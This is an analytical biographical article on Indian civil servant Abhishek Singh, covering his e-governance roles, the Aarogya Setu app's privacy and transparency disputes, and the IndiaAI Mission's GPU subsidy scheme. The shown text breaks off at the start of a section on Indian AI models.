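# Abhishek Singh: career of the Indian civil servant who led the IndiaAI Mission

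## Education, civil service and postings before 2019

Abhishek Singh is an officer of the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), India's senior generalist civil service, and has worked mostly in digital government since 2019. He led the IndiaAI Mission, the national artificial intelligence programme, until an order of 31 March 2026 moved him to the National Testing Agency (NTA), which runs India's largest entrance examinations under the Ministry of Education. He was still the NTA's director general in mid-September 2026, when he described its plans in Hindustan Times' *NTA aims to export Indian exam system as global 'digital public good'* (2026).

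Most of that work came under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which is responsible for the IndiaAI Mission and for Digital India, the central government's programme for putting public services and records online. When Singh first worked there, in about 2011, it was a department inside the communications ministry, and Digital India did not yet exist.

### How an IAS career works

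Singh is an IAS officer of the 1995 batch and belongs to the cadre of Nagaland, a small hill state on the border with Myanmar. An officer's batch is the year of recruitment, on which seniority depends, and the cadre is the state to which the officer permanently belongs. The Government of Nagaland's *Civil List of IAS officers of the Nagaland Cadre as on 01.04.2024* (2024) dates Singh's entry into service to 3 September 1995 and places him sixth of 54 officers.

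In the same list, officers who joined in 2022 and 2023 were Assistant Commissioners, and most direct recruits from the 2014 to 2018 batches were Deputy Commissioners, each running a district. Their seniors had moved to the state secretariat, where the posts rise from Secretary to Commissioner and Secretary, then Principal Secretary, then Chief Secretary. In Uttar Pradesh, the officer who runs a district is called the District Magistrate.

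Central deputation is a fixed term in the central government, away from the officer's state. Four of the six most senior officers on the Nagaland list, including Singh, were working for central ministries in April 2024. Tripathi reports in *Nagaland-Cadre IAS Officer Ajit K Ranjan Entrusted With Deputy Secy Role* that Ranjan, a more junior officer listed as a Deputy Commissioner in 2024, was given a post in the central personnel department in September 2025, with a term ending on 30 June 2028.

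Central ranks run from Deputy Secretary through Director, Joint Secretary and Additional Secretary to Secretary, the top civil-service post in a ministry. For the upper ranks, the government first "empanels" officers, clearing them for a rank before any particular post comes up. On 28 February 2026, for instance, the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet (2026) cleared a group of officers for Secretary posts, several of them from Singh's own batch. Ministries and states then put names forward for each vacancy. In a 2014 circular, *Filling up the post of Executive Director (North Zone)*, the Department of Personnel and Training asked for willing officers already cleared as Joint Secretaries for a job at the Food Corporation of India. The Appointments Committee, headed by the Prime Minister (India TV), approves the choice, and the personnel department issues the order.

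Most postings are short, so officers take over schemes midway and hand them on unfinished. This makes it difficult to credit any result to a single officer.

### Education and the first postings

Singh went to school in Ranchi, according to Indian Masterminds, and took a B.Tech in mechanical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur. IIT Kanpur's alumni page, *Mr. Abhishek Singh*, dates the degree to 1992. He then took an M.Tech in the same subject there, as a speaker's profile in IIMA's *Digital India* (2022) confirms. In May 2013 he finished a master's in public administration at Harvard Kennedy School as a Mason Fellow, part of a programme for mid-career officials from developing countries. IDSA, a defence think tank in Delhi where he once spoke, also mentions studies at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad.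 He studied urban management at Ahmedabad, according to Elets eGov's *Abhishek Singh appointed as the CEO of National eGovernance Division (NeGD)*.

The most useful dated account of Singh's early career is his own first-person profile on the website The Juice. News reports tend to follow it, or the official version behind it. *Abhishek Singh appointed director general of National Testing Agency*, a 2026 report on the trade site Indian Television, lists the same districts, agencies and floods in nearly the same words, so it does not independently confirm the profile. Singh could also be confused with two other people of the same name. One is a former member of parliament. The other, the subject of The Secretariat's *Abhishek Singh*, is a retired IAS officer of the 2011 batch from the cadre of Uttar Pradesh, where the older Singh also served.

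According to his own account, Singh worked in Nagaland from 1995 to 2001, in Uttar Pradesh from 2001 to 2005, and in Nagaland again from 2006 to 2009. He was Deputy Commissioner of Mokokchung district, probably during his first period in Nagaland. Eastern Mirror's *Labour reforms, unemployment, culture and the Nagaland vision* (2019) mentions the post without a date.

Singh served in Uttar Pradesh, outside his own cadre, on inter-cadre deputation, in effect a loan from one state to another. Elets eGov lists his jobs there as Chief Development Officer in Sultanpur, Special Secretary for Cultural Affairs, and District Magistrate of Budaun, Bulandshahr and Hardoi. Indian Bureaucracy's *Abhishek Singh IAS appointed as DG- National Informatics Centre (NIC)* also places the three District Magistrate posts in this deputation, but neither outlet dates them.

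Singh overstayed his loan to Uttar Pradesh from 9 May 2003 to 2 January 2006. The Department of Personnel and Training (2014) retroactively approved ("regularised") the overstay on 1 January 2014, with the agreement of both states. It gave no reason for the overstay and mentioned no penalty. If Singh arrived in 2001, more than half of his time in the state fell outside the approved term. The posting ended within a few days of the end date in his "2001-05".

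Singh's achievements as a magistrate are harder to establish. He describes building roads, irrigation canals, schools and hospitals, running elections, and managing droughts, floods and communal riots. He gives dates for only two projects, a Child's Environment Project in Budaun in 2001–02 and the polio vaccination campaign in Uttar Pradesh from 2001 to 2005, on which he worked with international agencies including UNICEF and the World Health Organization. He gives no figures for either, and the polio campaign was so large that one magistrate's contribution would be hard to detect in its results.

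He moved into computing during his second spell in Nagaland, when he was Secretary to the Governor and also Secretary for information technology. In the technology post, according to Good Governance Magazine (2011), he was directly involved in planning and setting up a state computer network, a state data centre and service centres where residents could deal with several government offices at a single counter. These were all part of a national plan, which he worked on from Delhi in his next job.

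### Service centres and e-District

The central government had approved the National e-Governance Plan, with 27 projects, on 18 May 2006, according to CAG, the national auditor. Singh joined the central Department of Information Technology as Director for e-governance. The profiles do not give the date he joined, but by July 2011 he headed two of the plan's main schemes, the Common Services Centres and e-District.

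A common services centre was a kiosk with a computer, an internet connection and a trained operator. Private companies bought the equipment, hired the staff and earned their money from the services they sold, and the government topped up their revenue where it fell short. The target was 100,000 centres for a country of some 600,000 villages (Dass 2011), and the approved cost was Rs 1,649 crore (16.49 billion rupees). A minister told India's Parliament that about 90,000 centres were in place by 28 February 2011. Singh put the number at around 95,000 in a magazine article from about the same time, and at 97,000 in another.

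The network came close to its planned size while he was in charge, but it had been growing since 2007, so much of the growth must predate him. He acknowledged that the rollout had "neither been timely nor smooth".

The number of kiosks was also a poor guide to their use. Singh named the lack of government services as one of the scheme's key problems. Operators sold mobile top-ups, railway tickets and photocopies, and took electricity bill payments. A villager who needed an income or caste certificate could get little more than a form from the kiosk until the government offices that issued these certificates also went online.

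In his second article, Singh described how e-District would fill that gap. A villager applies at the nearest centre. The application goes to the state's data centre, and a software gateway routes it to the right field office on the same day. A revenue official checks the proofs of address, income or caste and uploads the result, and the villager collects the document from the same kiosk. Each state needed only one software application and one database for all these services. Singh expected the arrangement to cut out middlemen. He considered training the most critical part, because local officials had to start using digital signatures and accept that they could serve people who never came to the office.

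Two districts in Kerala together handled more than one lakh (100,000) transactions in six months under the project, or roughly 8,000 a month each. That is a fair volume for a new system, though Kerala has long had some of India's highest literacy and was an easier place to begin than most. In April 2011 the government approved e-District for all 641 districts and expected to finish within two years. Singh received his Harvard degree in May 2013, a month after that period ended.

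Singh had limited control over this work. His department supplied standards, networks and other common infrastructure, but ministries and other departments had to carry out their own projects, as it explained in Governance Now's *Mobile platform will widen access, reach of services in rural areas*. The kiosks also had business troubles. Dass found that the partnership model had changed substantially from the one the states started with, and thought the newer version more sustainable. The companies were less comfortable, and in February 2012 the head of one large operator attacked a rival government scheme in an interview published by Sachdeva (2012) as *e-Panchayat is a serious threat to CSCs*. The government relaunched the centres in 2015 as CSC 2.0, according to *Common Service Centres (CSCs) and Public Service Delivery*, a later study of the scheme in Rajasthan. By the end of Singh's time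 in the department, there was a large network of kiosks and a workable design for the services they lacked, but no settled way to pay for them.

### The Food Corporation's depots

From 2014 to 2017 Singh was an Executive Director at the Food Corporation of India, the state company that buys, stores and moves grain for the government's subsidised food programme. He coordinated its work on information technology, engineering and storage. He held additional charge of the North Zone and of the post of chief vigilance officer, who investigates staff misconduct.

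The corporation's big computing project in those years was the Depot Online System. The idea was much older than Singh's posting. In an answer titled *Computerisation Project of FCI* (2003), a minister told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that the corporation wanted an online system to show the stock in any depot at any time. Some years later another minister told parliament that the existing system was fully operational from the district offices upwards, with stock positions posted on a website once a fortnight. Software for the depots had also been released, but many depots evidently kept using paper, since ending manual registers was still one of the promised benefits in 2016.

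Depot Online was to record grain from its arrival at a depot until it left. Managers would see the quantity and quality of stock on a dashboard, and the corporation could hold each depot responsible for its storage losses. In March 2015 the food minister, Ram Vilas Paswan, told parliament that the work would take six months from the signing of the software contract, according to Lok Sabha's *Depot Online System* (2015). By July he was promising that more than 2,000 depots would be online by March 2016, according to Restaurant India's *Over 2,000 FCI depots to go online by March 2016* (2015).

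The 2016 launch covered 30 depots. Paswan now expected to connect the corporation's own 554 depots by that July and the hired ones by March 2017, at an estimated cost of Rs 63 crore (630 million rupees), Gadgets 360 reported. The corporation was then using 1,928 depots. By November 2024, the system was running in about 1,900 owned and hired warehouses, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. The corporation has since replaced it with a newer platform, Anna Darpan, Storyboard18 reported.

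Depot Online therefore came late but reached nearly the whole network, and the corporation built and launched it while Singh was responsible for the corporation's computing. His own contribution is less clear, because the parliamentary answer and the launch report do not mention him. They refer to the minister, outside consultants and the National Informatics Centre, the government's in-house technology organisation, which Singh later headed. Paswan had also promised that the system would reduce leakages and losses, but the number of connected depots does not show whether it did.

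### Nagaland again, and a short stay in agricultural recruitment

Singh returned to his cadre in 2017. He says he served as Principal Secretary to the Chief Minister, the head of the state government, with additional charge of urban development and personnel. He says he was also Home Commissioner, in charge of the state's home department, in 2018. Eastern Mirror also gives his main title as Principal Secretary to the Chief Minister, but Elets eGov and Nagas Connect give it as Commissioner and Secretary to the Chief Minister, one rank lower in the state government. He may well have held both titles in turn, since officers can be promoted without changing jobs.

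By August 2019 he was back in Delhi as Secretary of the Agricultural Scientists Recruitment Board, which selects scientists for public agricultural research. Despite its title, the job ranked at Joint Secretary level. According to Indian Bureaucracy, the post was new and had a term of up to five years. Singh stayed for less than a year, and his profile on The Juice lists no job between Nagaland and MyGov, the central government's platform for informing and consulting citizens. The Appointments Committee moved him to MyGov at the same rank for the remainder of his central deputation, and he took over in October 2019.

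## MyGov, the National e-Governance Division and the Aarogya Setu app

At MyGov, Singh succeeded Arvind Gupta, a technology entrepreneur whose term had ended in July 2019. The platform was then five years old and had more than 7.9 million users, according to Business Standard's *Abhishek Singh new MyGov CEO* (2019). Singh soon took on additional posts.

| Body | What it does | Singh's time as its head |
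|---|---|---|
| MyGov | Explains government policy to citizens and collects their suggestions | October 2019 to October 2022 |
| National e-Governance Division (NeGD) | Manages and supports digital-government projects | November 2019 to about March 2024 |
| Digital India Corporation (DIC) | Not-for-profit company that houses MyGov and NeGD | By October 2020 to about March 2024 |
| Karmayogi Bharat | Runs the civil-service training platform | In post in October 2022; exact dates unclear |

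### The overlapping posts

Some of the dates are uncertain. Singh's profile on The Juice gives October 2022 as the end of his MyGov job, but an official biography published by SEMICON India lists all four posts together under "2019 to 2024". The earlier date is more likely for MyGov, since another officer, Akash Tripathi, was running it by October 2023.

In February 2022 the government made Singh's post at NeGD his main one and gave him the rank of Additional Secretary. Elets eGov then described MyGov as his previous job, but a speaker's profile at IIMA still listed him as its chief on 13 October 2022, so he probably kept it for some months as an additional post. An order by the Department of Personnel and Training (2024) put Tripathi in charge of both NeGD and DIC from 1 April 2024, which suggests that Singh had left them by then.

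The Digital India Corporation (DIC) began in 2001 as Media Lab Asia, a research venture between the Indian government and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Media Lab, and took its present name in 2017. MyGov and the National e-Governance Division (NeGD) are divisions of DIC, so for about two years Singh ran the company and two of its divisions.

As a not-for-profit company, DIC gave Singh more freedom than a ministry would have. He told Microsoft's Public Sector Future podcast that it could hire from the private sector and work closely with businesses and universities. Most of MyGov's several hundred staff came from the private sector. When MyGov wanted a chatbot for its website, Microsoft, Accenture and some Indian AI companies built one free of charge, "without going through the typical procurement processes". Singh presented this as a strength on Microsoft's own podcast. But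 procurement also records who got the work and why, and the lack of such a record became a problem with Aarogya Setu.

Much of MyGov's ordinary work was communication. Singh found that people preferred social media to MyGov's website, and shifted its effort to short videos. During the pandemic, his staff had to explain quarantine in languages that had no word for it. They also ran a campaign against false rumours and worked with Google to map shelters and community kitchens.

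MyGov's budget consultations also grew, from over 25,000 suggestions for one national budget to more than 40,000 for a later one, by Singh's count. He told Poon, in *Inside India's vision for post-Covid digital government*, that the later budget included some of these suggestions. He gave the example of a larger role for private companies, though the government could easily have had that idea without the consultation.

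### How Aarogya Setu worked

The government launched Aarogya Setu ("health bridge") on 2 April 2020 to speed up contact tracing, the search for people a Covid-19 patient might have infected. Health workers normally trace contacts by interviewing patients. The launch announcement, the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *AarogyaSetu* (2020), said the app would calculate each user's risk using Bluetooth, algorithms and artificial intelligence.

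New users entered their name, phone number, age, sex, profession and recent travel. These details went to a government server, which gave the phone a digital ID. The app also sent the user's location at registration, as the digital-rights group SFLC.in pointed out in *Aarogya Setu Privacy Policy*.

From then on, whenever two phones with the app came close, each stored the other's ID in a Bluetooth log. Each phone also saved its own latitude and longitude every 15 minutes, according to Sawant (2020). Both the IDs and the locations normally stayed on the phone. If the user tested positive, the app uploaded them, and the system alerted the people whose IDs appeared in the Bluetooth log. Users could also fill in a symptom questionnaire, and the app sent their location to the server each time they did.

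The app used Bluetooth to detect which users had been near each other and location data to determine where. Analysts at IIT Madras and the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru looked for new outbreaks by adding up the hours people had spent near infected users in areas smaller than a postal district.

The app's team announced in a post quoted by The Register (2020) that, by 11 May, phones had uploaded the Bluetooth and location logs of 13,287 users with Covid-19, or 0.013% of all users. This small share was reassuring, but it covered only the logs, and the server also held every user's registration details. Singh blurred this distinction when he told Elets eGov that the data of people at no risk did not reach the government server.

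He also said there that the government would keep no data for more than 60 days. It would delete ordinary users' data after 30 days and low-risk contacts' data after 45. But the government's *Aarogya Setu Data Access and Knowledge Sharing Protocol, 2020*, issued on 11 May, allowed contact, location and questionnaire data to be kept for up to 180 days, and longer if a review recommended it. Names, phone numbers and other personal details could be kept for as long as the protocol was in force, unless the user asked for their deletion.

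The 180 days may have been a maximum, with the shorter periods normally applied. But SFLC.in complained in *Our Analysis of Aarogya Setu's Updated Privacy Policy and Terms of Service* that users could not tell which period applied.

### Downloads and positive tests

On 19 May 2020 Singh defended the app in an interview, which The Free Press Journal published as *Aarogya Setu safest app in India* (2020). The app had reached 107 million downloads, in a country with about 500 million smartphone users.

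That was a huge number for an app less than seven weeks old, but the app could record a meeting only if both people had it. If users had been spread evenly among smartphone owners, it would have recorded fewer than one in twenty meetings between two smartphone owners. Users were probably clustered in cities and offices, where the app would have recorded a larger share. The download count also includes people who deleted the app or switched off Bluetooth.

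Singh said almost 23% of the Bluetooth contacts who took a test were positive, which he offered as evidence that the alerts were detecting real infections. He also said the app was helping to identify hotspots seven days earlier than would have been possible without it.

The 23% rate suggests that the app's alerts were not random, but it does not measure how many infections would have gone unnoticed without the app. Many of the contacts may have been relatives or colleagues of a patient, whom health workers would have found by asking. Others may have had symptoms and been about to get tested anyway. The rate also excludes people who received an alert but were not tested, and Singh did not say how many people had been tested. To measure the app's benefit, officials would have needed to compare its contacts with those found by ordinary tracing in the same places and count the infections that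 only the app had found.

In October the ministry said that almost 25% of the people whom the app had advised to take a test were positive, compared with 7–8% of all tests, according to a statement reproduced by SCC Online. The ministry concluded that the app had made testing more efficient. But close contacts of patients should test positive more often than people tested in general, however officials find them. Any competent tracing system should therefore produce such a gap, and it does not show that the app did better than a health worker tracing contacts by telephone.

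### Privacy, compulsion and the code

Critics objected first to the amount of information the app collected. Singh said Singapore's TraceTogether app had inspired the developers, but Aarogya Setu recorded location as well as Bluetooth contacts. It also gave each user a fixed ID, which SFLC.in warned could reveal the user's identity. The legal scholar Arun argued in *India's Contact Tracing App Is a Bridge Too Far* that the government could have tracked local trends without identifying anyone.

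Singh replied that the app took personal details only once and then anonymised them with the ID. This overstated the anonymity, because he said in ThePrint's *User data in Aarogya Setu fully secure, app won't share personal details* that users who reported symptoms would get a phone call, so somebody had to be able to connect their answers to their phone numbers. He also told ThePrint that the app used location only to alert the user, but the government was using it to look for hotspots too.

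Singh also said that only government health representatives received the data, but the protocol allowed sharing with other ministries, and in some cases with third parties, where strictly necessary for the health response. India had no data-protection law at the time. Singh said the app met the standards of a privacy bill then before Parliament, but the unpassed bill gave users no enforceable rights.

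On 1 May the Home Ministry ordered every public and private employee to use the app and made employers responsible for ensuring that all their staff did so. Nachiappan (2020), in *Aarogya Setu*, reported that people who refused could face fines or jail. MyGov did not issue the order, but Singh said he wanted every smartphone owner in the country to download the app.

The ministry relaxed its rules on 17 May, after objections from businesses and privacy groups. Employers now had to make only their "best effort" to get employees to use the app, The Wire reported, but air and rail passengers and most central government employees still needed it. The travel rules loosened later, but some residents' associations, gyms and delivery companies kept requiring the app, so for many people it was still not voluntary.

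In early May, the French security researcher Baptiste Robert announced that he had found a security flaw in the app. The app's team answered that he had not proved any user's personal information to be at risk. Robert then explained that by giving the app a false location, he could see how many users near a place of his choosing were infected or unwell. According to NDTV, he reported five people unwell at the Prime Minister's Office, two at the army headquarters and one infected person at the parliament.

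Robert had published counts, not names, but a count for a small enough area can identify a person. He said he could have checked whether anyone in a particular house was ill. MyGov published a point-by-point reply, and two weeks later Singh still maintained that no app in use in India had greater privacy features.

Outsiders could not check that claim when he made it because the code was closed, and until 24 May the terms of service forbade reverse-engineering the app. On 26 May, at a press conference where Singh was one of the speakers, the government released the code of the Android version. It also offered rewards of up to Rs 100,000 to people who found security flaws (Pandey, *DG, NIC briefs at the press conference on Release of Aarogya Setu*). The iPhone code followed in August.

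This was a real but incomplete concession. The government had still not released its server code when Parsheera, Narendran and colleagues reviewed the changes later in 2020 in *Analysis of India's Aarogya Setu app*. Without that code, outsiders could not confirm what happened to data after a phone sent it. Some activists also complained that the published Android code did not match the version people were using.

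The government eventually ended the app's contact tracing. It deleted the contact-tracing data with effect from 1 April 2021, according to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Protocol for Aarogya Setu Data* (2024), a reply to a question in Parliament. According to that reply, only national and state health officials had been able to access the data. An earlier reply, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Aarogya Setu Data Accessibility and Sharing Protocol* (2022), also listed disaster-management authorities. The app continued as a general health app connected to the national digital health programme. SFLC.in had suspected in May 2020 that something like this might happen.

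### Who built the app

The launch announcement mentioned only a public-private partnership, and journalists variously credited MyGov and NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The protocol named the National Informatics Centre (NIC) as the developer. MediaNama reported that Arnab Kumar had led the project at NITI Aayog and that Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, had drafted the privacy policy. Three of the four people who wrote the Parsheera review also worked at Trilegal, so their criticisms are harder to dismiss as hostile.

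Singh said government teams built the Aarogya Setu app in 15 days with industry volunteers who were available during the lockdown. The ministry said it took about 21 days. In May, nearly two months after the launch, the ministry published contributors' names with the code.

In August 2020 the journalist Saurav Das used India's Right to Information Act to request the whole file on the app's creation, including the original proposal, approvals, minutes of meetings and correspondence with private contributors. The ministry passed the request to NeGD, which Singh headed. NeGD took almost two months to reply that the matter had nothing to do with it. NIC, the official developer, said it did not hold the information.

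Das complained to the Central Information Commission, which enforces the Act. In *Saurav Das vs Deptt Of Information Technology on 27 October, 2020*, the information commissioner, Sarna (2020), called it "extremely preposterous" that the officials could not say who had created the app or where the files were. Sarna ordered four officials to explain why they should not face penalties. She also had a copy of the order sent to Singh's office at MyGov because, according to the app's website, MyGov owned and maintained its content.

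Singh responded that there was no confusion. He said in OrissaPOST's *No confusion on who created Aarogya Setu app* (2020) that NIC and the ministry had made the app with private partners. This answered only the simplest part of Das's request, which also asked how officials approved the project and what they had discussed with the companies involved.

At the next hearing, on 24 November, an NeGD officer apologised unconditionally for the earlier replies and blamed poor coordination. The commission found no intention to hide information and dropped the case against the officials, according to The Wire's *Centre Apologises for 'Irresponsible Submissions' Regarding Aarogya Setu Before CIC*. Das had asked to attend but did not get permission.

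Das took the matter to the Delhi High Court, where the government's lawyer said that the team had built the app at no cost in a war-like emergency and that all the relevant information was already public. The judge told both sides to draw up a chart comparing what Das had asked for with what he had received, according to *Delhi HC issues notice to govt in petition challenging denial of RTI* by the Internet Freedom Foundation, which was supporting his case.

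The app was most likely a joint product, with NIC as its formal developer, Kumar leading the work at NITI Aayog, and volunteers doing much of the work. Singh's clearest contribution was promoting the app and defending it in public. He also spoke of bringing in the volunteers, but he was one of several officials involved, and the surviving accounts do not credit him with the design.

### The Covid chatbot, DigiLocker and UMANG

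MyGov also answered questions about Covid-19 through a WhatsApp chatbot, separate from the one on its website. The service began under Singh, who later described it in the title of a case study as the world's largest WhatsApp chatbot. He did not say how many people used it when he described it to Elets eGov during the pandemic.

DigiLocker, launched in 2015 and run by NeGD, is a digital wallet for official documents such as driving licences, tax records and school certificates. With an applicant's permission, a college can check a school certificate electronically instead of writing to the school board and waiting for a reply, as it once had to. In about 2022 Singh told Microsoft's podcast that DigiLocker had grown from 30 million to more than 100 million users in a year and held over 4.5 billion documents.

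This was the largest growth of any service Singh had taken over. The pandemic helped, because students could not hand in papers in person. His division had to bring in more institutions and keep the system running as demand tripled. A thousand universities had joined a related scheme for storing course credits. The figures do not measure how often people used their accounts.

Singh also inherited UMANG, an app launched in 2017 that brings together many government services. People can use it to check a pension or find a hospital with the right type of blood. Singh wanted to connect the services behind the app so that one ministry could use information another already held. He told Poon about plans to let people use UMANG by voice, but gave no user numbers.

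Connecting services meant settling basic questions, such as how to record a name. When NeGD worked on driving licences, it found that some states used separate boxes for first and last names, and that the order varied. The solution was a single box in which people could write their name as they liked. Every other field on the form needed a similar decision.

Singh told the podcast that about 500 million Indians were not online and that most of them could not read. To reach them, he still relied on the village kiosks he had overseen a decade earlier, which by then numbered about 400,000. People without a smartphone could call an automated telephone line for Covid-19 advice.

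When Aarogya Setu had 82 million downloads, Singh told ThePrint that the kiosks had also helped 15 million elderly people install it. That would be nearly one download in five, which is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same interview that few older people were using the app.

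## The IndiaAI Mission: computing power, models and safety policy

Singh's work on AI policy began with INDIAai, a national AI portal. The IT minister launched it on 30 May 2020, four days after the release of Aarogya Setu's code. According to Informatics, NIC's magazine, NeGD was to run the portal jointly with NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry.

### From a website to a national mission

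India Education Diary's *National AI Portal (INDIAai) celebrates its first anniversary today* (2021) reported that the portal published more than 550 articles and listed over 250 start-ups in its first year. Singh opened the anniversary event and promised more coverage of AI projects in the public sector. Ajay Sawhney, then the MeitY Secretary, spoke at the event of an "AI mission that is now taking shape". The ministry was therefore already discussing the idea while Singh was working on the portal, almost three years before the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission. Singh's part in those discussions is unclear.

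He was also prominent, mostly as a host, at RAISE, a five-day government summit on "responsible AI for social empowerment" in October 2020. He moderated the session that followed the Prime Minister's inauguration of the summit, according to Elets eGov's *RAISE 2020*. The agenda from IndiaAI (2020) lists him in a conversation on building responsible AI by design, and as the speaker who opened and closed the final session.

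In about 2021, Singh told Poon about a planned voice tool for UMANG that would cover every government service in many Indian languages. He expected it to be ready in three to six months. He again spoke of voice access in 2025, when TIME magazine put him on TIME100 AI, its list of influential people in AI. He told the magazine that "a farmer should be able to call a toll-free number" and ask what to do for a crop, according to Deccan Herald's *Who are persons of Indian origin in Time’s 2025 list*.

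Both plans were for people who struggle with screens and typing, but the first required a smartphone app and the second only a telephone. Four years after the first promise, Singh was still talking about what a farmer should be able to do.

Singh's digital services have several documented links to the mission. NeGD helped run the portal, and the mission now publishes from the portal's web address. NeGD also ran YUVAi, an AI programme for school pupils. The mission belongs to a division of DIC, the company Singh headed until around the month the Cabinet approved the mission. His later duties included Bhashini, the government's translation and speech service, according to a profile by the International Institute of Communications.

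This experience may have led to his appointment as the mission's head or shaped its design, but that is only an inference. The mission's dataset platform and its tools for farming and government resemble his earlier work, though its largest part, a scheme for renting out AI chips, does not.

### Singh's posts and powers

By 2024 Singh had moved from NeGD, where he had been an Additional Secretary, to a post of the same rank in the ministry itself, probably around the time Tripathi succeeded him. Singh's term was due to end on 3 December 2024, but the Appointments Committee extended it to 20 June 2026, according to Indian Masterminds' *Central Deputation Tenure of IAS Officer Abhishek Singh Extended*.

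The date he became the mission's chief executive is uncertain, but he held the title by October 2024, when he spoke at a summit in Mumbai organised by the chipmaker Nvidia. In June 2025 he also became Director General of NIC, the official developer of Aarogya Setu. Indian Bureaucracy reported that NIC was now his main post and that he kept his ministry post as an additional charge. His AI duties formally belonged to the ministry post.

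The Cabinet approved the mission and its budget on 7 March 2024. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, answered for it in Parliament and announced its main decisions, including the choice of companies to build AI models. S. Krishnan, the MeitY Secretary, was Singh's superior. Singh ran the division that invited bids, dealt with suppliers and assessed proposals. In April 2025 he told Chintapali that "we are currently assessing and evaluating the proposals" for models (*Building India's AI Future*, 2025). He probably had considerable influence over who received support and how quickly, but he did not decide the size of the programme.

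### What the money was for

The Cabinet set aside Rs 10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees) over five years. MeitY's reply to Parliament, *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), divides the money between seven "pillars" and overheads.

| Part of the mission | Purpose | Rs crore |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Access to AI chips | 4,563.36 |
| Innovation Centre | Indian AI models | 1,971.37 |
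| Startup Financing | Funding for AI start-ups | 1,942.50 |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships and training labs | 882.94 |
| Application Development | AI tools for health, farming and other fields | 689.05 |
| Datasets Platform | Data for training models | 199.55 |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Safety tools and guidelines | 20.46 |
| Overheads and contingency | Running costs | 102.69 |

Little of this money had arrived by the time Singh left. By 9 February 2026, nearly two years into the five-year programme, IndiaAI had received Rs 400.94 crore, or 3.9% of the total, according to a critical analysis on veda.ng that cites a later reply to Parliament.

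The design explains part of the gap, because the government subsidises the use of chips instead of buying them in advance. Other parts of the mission were also slow. It planned to support 13,500 students, but little more than 200 had received fellowships by July 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025). The dataset platform, AIKosh, grew faster, from over 3,000 datasets that July to more than 5,500 by December, according to the bureau's updated *Transforming India with AI* (2025).

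### How the computing scheme works

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the main chips used to train and run AI models. They are expensive, and a start-up or university may need hundreds of them for only a few months. The mission therefore arranges for private cloud companies to rent out their GPUs at agreed prices, and pays part of the rent.

IndiaAI invited suppliers to apply on 16 August 2024. Nineteen companies bid, and ten passed the technical checks, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). They quoted hourly prices, and the lowest bids set the rates for the scheme.

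The ten companies had offered 18,693 GPUs by 7 February 2025. Six weeks later, MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025) listed 14,517 on offer at the lowest rates, which averaged Rs 115 an hour. The number presumably fell because some suppliers would not match the winning prices. The mission then opened further rounds, planned for every quarter, in which suppliers had to match or undercut the existing rates.

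Start-ups, small firms, universities, students and public bodies apply for GPUs through an online portal, and IndiaAI approves them. The government pays up to 40% of the cost and the user pays the rest. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* lists each allocation's GPU type and number, supplier, subsidy, project length and the date by which the applicant must start.

The government advertises a subsidised price of Rs 65 an hour. This is probably an average, since Rs 115 less the 40% subsidy is Rs 69. The chips needed for large models cost more. The lowest bid for an Nvidia H100, widely used for such work, was Rs 153 an hour, according to veda.ng. The subsidy reduces that to Rs 92, the price given in Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*.

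The terms for companies building Indian models are less clear. A person familiar with the scheme said the government would cover all their computing costs, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau put the support at up to 25%, in a mix of grants and equity.

The reported terms for Sarvam AI match neither account. According to press reports that veda.ng cites, its subsidy was Rs 98.68 crore towards a bill of Rs 246.71 crore for 4,096 H100s over six months. That is the ordinary rate of 40%, but the government could also convert its support into a 1–2% stake in the company. The rules may have changed over time, but the government should publish clearer terms for a scheme that can make it a shareholder in a private company.

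### How many GPUs, and how many in use

The government's GPU total passed 34,000 on 30 May 2025, according to Digital India's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs*. The Press Information Bureau's paper of 12 October 2025 gave a total of 38,000. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reported that a minister told Parliament on 25 March 2026, days before Singh's transfer, that the total was 38,231.

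Tech Observer's *Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI chief, named NTA Director General in reshuffle* dates the 38,000 figure to February 2025. That must be a mistake, because the ministry's figure that month was less than half as large.

These totals count GPUs that suppliers had agreed to provide, not all of which were running. In February 2025 the ministry said 14,461 were installed. When Singh reviewed progress with the suppliers on 16 June, about 17,300 of the 34,333 approved GPUs were installed, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. Suppliers had installed fewer than 3,000 more GPUs since February, although the approved total had nearly doubled.

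The first group of suppliers had until 7 August 2025 to finish installing their GPUs. Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* reported that two of them, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had so far installed none.

Suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, of which IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users. Users were running 7,418, or 22% of the committed total. These figures are quoted by veda.ng from an Economic Times report on a letter IndiaAI sent its suppliers. The Takshashila Institution, a policy think tank, had warned in 2025 that difficult eligibility rules would leave chips idle.

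The 22% figure suggests that by this stage the main problem was getting GPUs to users, a job that fell to Singh's division, even allowing for the fact that new schemes normally have some spare capacity and suppliers need chips ready before large projects start. News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026) reports that of the 190 approved projects in March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies, 46 to start-ups and small firms and 27 to researchers.

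The scheme also left India dependent on foreign chips. According to the report on News On AIR, the state broadcaster's site, one country makes most GPUs. Singh discussed Indian-made GPUs in his interview with Chintapali, but the chips reportedly allocated to Sarvam were Nvidia's. Cheap rental lets more Indian companies use such chips, but it would not protect them if a foreign government restricted exports.

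### The Indian models

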